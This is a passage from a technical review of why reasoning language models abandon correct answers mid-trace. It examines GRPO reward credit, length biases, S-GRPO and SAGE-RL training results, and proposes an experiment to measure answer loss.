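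Those shares probably overstate how well voting does, since they use the better results and may include gains from the higher token limit. They also compare different models, and an oracle that picks from forced answers after every line has more chances to be right than one that picks from a few dozen continuations. A share of 100% is not a realistic target, because some of the answers an oracle picks are correct only by luck, and no rule could identify those without the answer key.

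The simplest selector chooses between two answers, the one the model gives before any reasoning and the one it gives after. It could raise accuracy by at most the share of questions that the model gets right before reasoning and wrong after, which was at most 11% in the tests by Ballon and colleagues. An imperfect selector can easily lower accuracy, because reasoning corrects far more answers than it spoils. Suppose reasoning changes 10% of answers from right to wrong and 30% from wrong to right. A selector that restores half of the first group adds 5 points, but reversing one in six of the second group cancels that gain. Choosing at random would lower accuracy by 10 points.

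### Majorities as evidence of knowledge

A single lucky guess is enough to produce an oracle's gain, but not a majority. Suppose the correct answer is 41 and a model guesses independently among 41, 47 and 53 at eight points in the trace. It gives 41 at least once 96% of the time, but at least five times only 9% of the time. A majority for the right answer is therefore much harder to explain by chance, and it can be found without the answer key. In real traces the votes are correlated, so the 9% figure is too low.

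A majority for the right answer shows that the model tends to reach it, but not that the model can tell it is right. If a model reaches the correct answer, 41, in 60% of its attempts, a majority vote will usually select 41 even if nothing in the hidden states marks it as correct. To show self-assessment, a score would have to pick the right answer more often than an unweighted vote over the same candidates, especially when the right answer is in the minority.

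Fresh runs from the question alone, suggested earlier as a comparison for lucky hits, would also show whether the majority for 41 depends on the trace. If they produce 41 as often as the restarts do, a majority vote among them would correct the error without using the trace.

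## Whether training teaches models to second-guess correct answers

Exit rules and voting do not change the model. If models learn in training to second-guess correct answers, different training might keep them from abandoning those answers. The most likely cause of this second-guessing is a reward that depends only on the final answer.

### What a final-answer reward reinforces

DeepSeek-R1 and many later open models learned to reason through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method from 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and a program scores each one, with a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive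 and less likely if it is negative.

In an example group of four responses to the invented question whose answer is 41, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Response | What the trace does | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Derives 41 and stops | 1 | +1 |
| B | Derives 41, checks it and keeps it | 1 | +1 |
| C | Derives 41, checks it and switches to 47 | 0 | −1 |
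| D | Derives 47 and stops | 0 | −1 |

The check in B gets as much credit as the derivation, even though it changed nothing. In C, the correct derivation gets the same penalty as the switch to the wrong answer, 47. Much of this error cancels out over many responses. The derivation of 41 appears in A, B and C, for a total of +1, while the switch to 47 appears only in C, for a total of −1. A final-answer reward therefore discourages switching away from a right answer, but not checks that leave the answer unchanged.

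The discouragement is also weak when models rarely abandon right answers. Suppose a model always checks a right answer and overturns it 2% of the time. If all eight responses in a group reach the right answer, there is an 85% chance that none of them abandons it. All eight rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In most of the other groups, only one response abandons the answer. It gets an advantage of about −2.6, but the penalty again applies to the whole trace, including the correct derivation.

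Checking raises the reward much more on questions where first answers are often wrong. A model that can't distinguish these questions from others will learn to check its answer on every question, as the cost-of-checking account predicts.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why such a reward would favor repeated attempts. The paper treats a trace as a series of attempts at a solution. After each failure, the model identifies a step as wrong and becomes less likely to repeat it. If it often finds the earliest error, the number of attempts it needs grows polynomially with the length of the solution, while the number of independent attempts needed can grow exponentially. If it finds only late errors, reviewing failed attempts gives no such advantage. The paper also shows that, in a simplified form of reinforcement learning, the best policy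 for adding attempts follows the same updating rule.

However, the search in this theory ends as soon as an attempt is correct, so it can never lose a right answer. The theory explains why training might teach a model to retry after a failure but not why the model would retry after a success. In real traces on AIME 2025, though, Wolf and colleagues found that passages of self-correction sometimes sharply raised the chance of eventually succeeding and sometimes lowered it.

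The habit of checking answers appears before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The base model already wrote phrases such as "Wait" and "Let's check if we made an error". R1-Zero did this more often, but its responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a habit that the base model picked up from its training text.

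### Penalties that depend on length

The original GRPO formula has another feature that could affect traces that lose the right answer. It averages over the tokens of each response, so that

weight per token = advantage / number of tokens.

With an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.001 in a wrong 1,000-token response and −0.0001 in a wrong 10,000-token response. A model that switches from 41 to 47 therefore gets a weaker penalty on the switch if its response is longer. For right answers, dividing by length favors short responses, because each token gets more credit.

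Liu and colleagues identified this bias in March 2025 and argued that it partly explains why responses, especially wrong ones, grow longer during training. They found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, an older method, although the PPO formula doesn't include it. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes this division and the one by the standard deviation. In their tests, it stopped wrong responses from growing steadily longer.

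The bias cannot be the main reason that models recheck right answers, since it works against long correct traces. But it may make wrong traces longer, including those that reached the right answer and then abandoned it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some support for the role of wrong responses. It used a simpler training method and found that models trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones.

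Training recipes have since diverged. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight per unit of advantage. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on training a medical reasoning model, adopts this correction. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several formulas and finds that, on a small Qwen3 model, GRPO's original averaging leaves wrong responses longer than right ones.

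GSPO, another successor to GRPO, keeps the division by response length. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias has little effect in GRPO, where right and wrong responses roughly balance, but a larger one in GSPO. GSPO limits updates for whole responses instead of single tokens, which upsets that balance. Some recipes published in 2026 still have this well-known bias, though they don't show what the largest developers use.

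### Fine-tuning on more or fewer checks

To test directly what models learn from checking, Kang and colleagues varied the number of checks in the training data. They built six datasets of 28 million tokens each from the shortened DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B traces described earlier. Each dataset uses a different cutoff, from the first stated answer (cut-at-1) to the sixth (cut-at-6). Because later cutoffs leave longer traces, the cut-at-6 dataset covers only 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 for cut-at-1.

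The researchers fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset. On average, models trained on cut-at-6 traces were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on cut-at-1 traces. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from the text after them. Yet the cut-at-6 models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after their first answer.

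This is clear causal evidence that models learn how much to check from the traces they imitate, but not that they learn to abandon right answers. The 0.3 points are the change in wrong answers corrected minus the change in right answers abandoned, so the extra checking may have had little effect on either, or increased both.

The improvement in first answers is surprising, since the extra training text comes after the first answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks show the model several ways to solve the same problem. If so, traces full of rechecking are useful training data even where the checks add almost nothing, and removing these traces to prevent second-guessing could make the model's first answers less accurate.

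In another experiment, they varied how often the training traces contained a successful correction. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had two Qwen3-8B traces, one that replaced a wrong answer with the right one and one whose stated answers were all right. They built five datasets that used the corrective trace for 0% to 100% of the problems. The repair rate below is the chance that the next stated answer is right when the current one is wrong.

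| Problems with a corrective trace | Llama repair rate | Llama accuracy | Qwen repair rate | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Neither the repair rate nor accuracy rose with the share of corrective traces. Training on more examples of corrected answers did not make these models more likely to correct their own wrong answers. It might still have made them more likely to change right answers, which the repair rate doesn't measure. Accuracy gives no sign of this, but a small increase in abandoned correct answers would not show up there.

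### Rewarding the first correct exit

Fine-tuning on shorter traces teaches a model to stop at its first answer whether or not it is right. Dai, Yang and Si (2025), in *S-GRPO*, designed a reward that depends on where in a trace the right answer becomes available. Ordinary GRPO compares separate traces, while S-GRPO compares exits from a single trace:

1. The model writes a full trace and answers.
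2. The training program cuts the trace at eight random points and forces an answer at each.
3. The earliest correct answer earns a reward of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Wrong answers earn 0.
4. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the average.

The invented trace from the first section shows how this method treats a correct answer that the model abandons. If the program cuts the trace at the first four checkpoints, the forced answers are 53, 41, 47 and 47, and the full trace ends with 47. The rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the exit with 41 has an advantage of +0.8 and the other four have −0.2 each.

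These responses share text, so the advantages add up. The passage between the first and second checkpoints appears in the response that exits with 41 and in the three later responses that end in 47, so its total is +0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. The next passage, where the trace turns to the wrong formula, appears only in those three later responses, so its total is −0.6. S-GRPO therefore rewards the work that reached 41 and penalises what followed. It still divides by response length, which changes the sizes of these totals but not their signs. Plain GRPO would give both passages the same advantage.

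This reward cannot distinguish an answer the model worked out from a lucky guess. If an early forced answer happens to be right, it earns the full reward, and the later answer that the model worked out earns half.

The next table compares S-GRPO with plain GRPO, averaged over GSM8K, AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, S-GRPO | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, S-GRPO |
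|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.0% | 76.1% | 9,248 | 3,556 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.2% | 81.1% | 6,809 | 3,253 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 8,150 | 4,922 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.5% | 85.8% | 7,521 | 4,322 |

S-GRPO cut average response length by 40% to 62% compared with plain GRPO, without lowering average accuracy. Its gains in accuracy are less certain. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, they come entirely from MATH-500, where plain GRPO left the model 9.5 points less accurate than before the extra training. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods are level on average.

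Dai and colleagues report a gain of up to 6.08 points over the original models. That figure is based on an average of 70.02% for the original 7-billion-parameter model, but the model's five published scores average 72.18%. The corrected gain is 3.9 points, and plain GRPO achieved nearly all of it.

One variant comes close to testing whether better credit assignment helps models keep the correct answers they reach. It kept the exits from a single trace but gave every correct answer a reward of 1. When the answers in a trace are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from traces that contain both. These include every trace in which the cuts show the model abandoning a correct answer. The variant was tested on Qwen3-8B.

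| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 82.3% | 8,150 |
| Exits from one trace, equal rewards | 83.0% | 8,179 |
| Exits from one trace, halving rewards (S-GRPO) | 84.3% | 4,922 |

Equal rewards raised accuracy by 0.7 points, which could be chance, and left the length unchanged. The gain would probably have been larger if lost answers were common and easy to prevent by assigning credit correctly. But most of the useful groups probably came from traces that were wrong at first and right later, as happens with most solved problems. Training on those traces rewards further reasoning, which may have outweighed the effect of training on traces that lost a correct answer.

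The preference for early exits improved accuracy more. It may have kept models from losing correct answers, but it also helps them finish before they reach the token limit. S-GRPO's advantage over the original models was much larger under tight limits than under generous ones. The preference can also change how a model solves a problem, not only when it stops. In one published example, the trained model reached the right answer by a more direct route, while the original model's trace gave a wrong answer when cut to the same length.

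### SAGE and the step where the answer first appears

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, measure how much a model writes after reaching the right answer. They split each trace into steps at its line breaks and calculate

ratio of the first correct step = position of the first step with the right answer / total number of steps.

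If the right answer first appears in step 12 of 20, the ratio is 0.6. On MATH-500, more than half of the correct responses from each of three models had a ratio below 1. In one example, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. Huang and colleagues calculate the ratio only for responses that end correctly, so it measures redundant text and excludes responses that reach the right answer but end with a wrong one.

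The search method SAGE looks for shorter traces to which the model assigns high probability. It keeps m partial traces, samples 2m possible next steps for each, and retains the m extended traces with the highest average log-probability per token. When a new step closes a trace, SAGE accepts that trace as a finished response. With m = 2, it compares eight extended traces in each round and keeps two.

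In a test with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 MATH-500 problems, ordinary sampling got 84 right and used 3,419 tokens on average. SAGE with m = 4 got 92 right and used 2,655. Shorter responses alone did not explain the improvement, since a related search that ranked candidates only by their latest token used 2,129 tokens but got 79 right.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop. Their main evidence is that, on paths with high average probability, the closing marker ranks first among the candidate tokens when it appears. This shows that the model is confident in closing those traces, but the test does not compare right answers with wrong ones, and a model could be just as confident in closing a trace after a fluent mistake. Supporting the unused-knowledge account would require a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

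SAGE-RL uses the search during training. In each group of eight responses, SAGE finds two and ordinary sampling produces the other six. The reward still depends only on the final answer. Nothing else changes, so plain GRPO is a good control. The table averages the published results for MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench.

| Model | Accuracy: original / GRPO / SAGE-GRPO | Tokens: original / GRPO / SAGE-GRPO |
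|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.7% / 42.6% / 44.3% | 9,451 / 6,815 / 5,672 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 44.7% / 46.7% / 47.2% | 7,114 / 6,426 / 5,951 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.1% / 56.0% / 57.0% | 8,889 / 6,816 / 4,895 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% / 69.5% / 70.1% | 12,902 / 9,134 / 7,004 |

The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that SAGE-RL raised scores by 2.1% on average with 44.1% fewer tokens. Those figures appear to be relative to the original models. Compared with plain GRPO, SAGE-GRPO was about 0.9 points more accurate on average across the four models and used 7% to 28% fewer tokens. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the four, was no more accurate than before the extra training.

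Plain GRPO also shortened every model's traces, even though its reward does not depend on length. This is probably because the prompt and response together were limited to 9,216 tokens, and a trace that reached the limit before giving an answer earned nothing. Rewarding only the final answer does not always shorten traces. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, plain GRPO left lengths about the same for three models and raised them by 19% for the fourth.

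After SAGE-GRPO training, fewer correct responses on MATH-500 continued past the first right answer, and the average ratio rose, so the models had learned to write less after reaching it. Writing less after an answer gives a model fewer chances to abandon it if it is right, but also fewer chances to correct it if it is wrong. Accuracy and length alone cannot show whether S-GRPO or SAGE-RL kept models from abandoning correct answers, because better first answers could produce the same gain in accuracy.

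### Comparing models before and after training

Kang and colleagues compared two existing models before and after reinforcement learning, rather than varying the training data or method as the experiments above did. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. The contribution of the text after the first answer rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

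As first answers improve, there are fewer wrong ones to repair and more right ones to spoil. At the rates assumed earlier, with 20% of wrong answers repaired and 2% of right ones spoiled, the contribution would have fallen by about 1.7 points in the smaller model and 1.0 in the larger. It rose slightly instead, so the models either became better at repairing wrong answers or spoiled a smaller share of right ones.

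This is only weak evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to abandon correct answers, because the changes are small and could be noise. Losses could also have become more common if repairs improved enough to hide them.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models changed their leading answer less often along the trace and settled on an answer earlier, which is the opposite of learned second-guessing. However, instruction tuning is not training for long reasoning, and the researchers describe these comparisons as descriptive only. Two published versions of a model can differ in data, length of training and output format as well as in the method being studied.

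### The missing experiment

None of this work trains the same model under different rewards and then counts how often each version loses a right answer. Such an experiment would need three copies of one starting model, trained on the same questions for the same number of steps:

- One copy gets the ordinary final-answer reward.
- Another also gets credit for a right answer reached partway through, and a penalty for the text that overturns it.
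- The last gets the final-answer reward with a length penalty, adjusted so that its traces are as long as the second copy's.

The researchers would then force answers at the same number of points in each copy's traces, and take the same measurements on the starting model. They would report losses as a share of the traces that had reached a right answer, and gains as a share of those that had been wrong. If the copy with the ordinary reward loses right answers more often than the starting model does, the reward has taught it to abandon them. If the copy with mid-trace credit loses them less often than the copy with the length penalty, the credit has prevented losses that shorter traces alone would not have prevented.

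Forced answers matter here because a penalty on changed answers could train a model to write down fewer answers before the end. Counting only stated answers could then make the training look successful even if the model still abandoned the right answer just as often.

The measurement would take little compute compared with the training. Detecting a fall in the loss rate from 3% to 1.5% of traces with 80% power would require about 1,500 independent traces from each copy, and more if several traces came from the same problem. The equal-reward variant of S-GRPO is already close to the second copy, so a good start would be to force answers in its traces and in those of the GRPO model.
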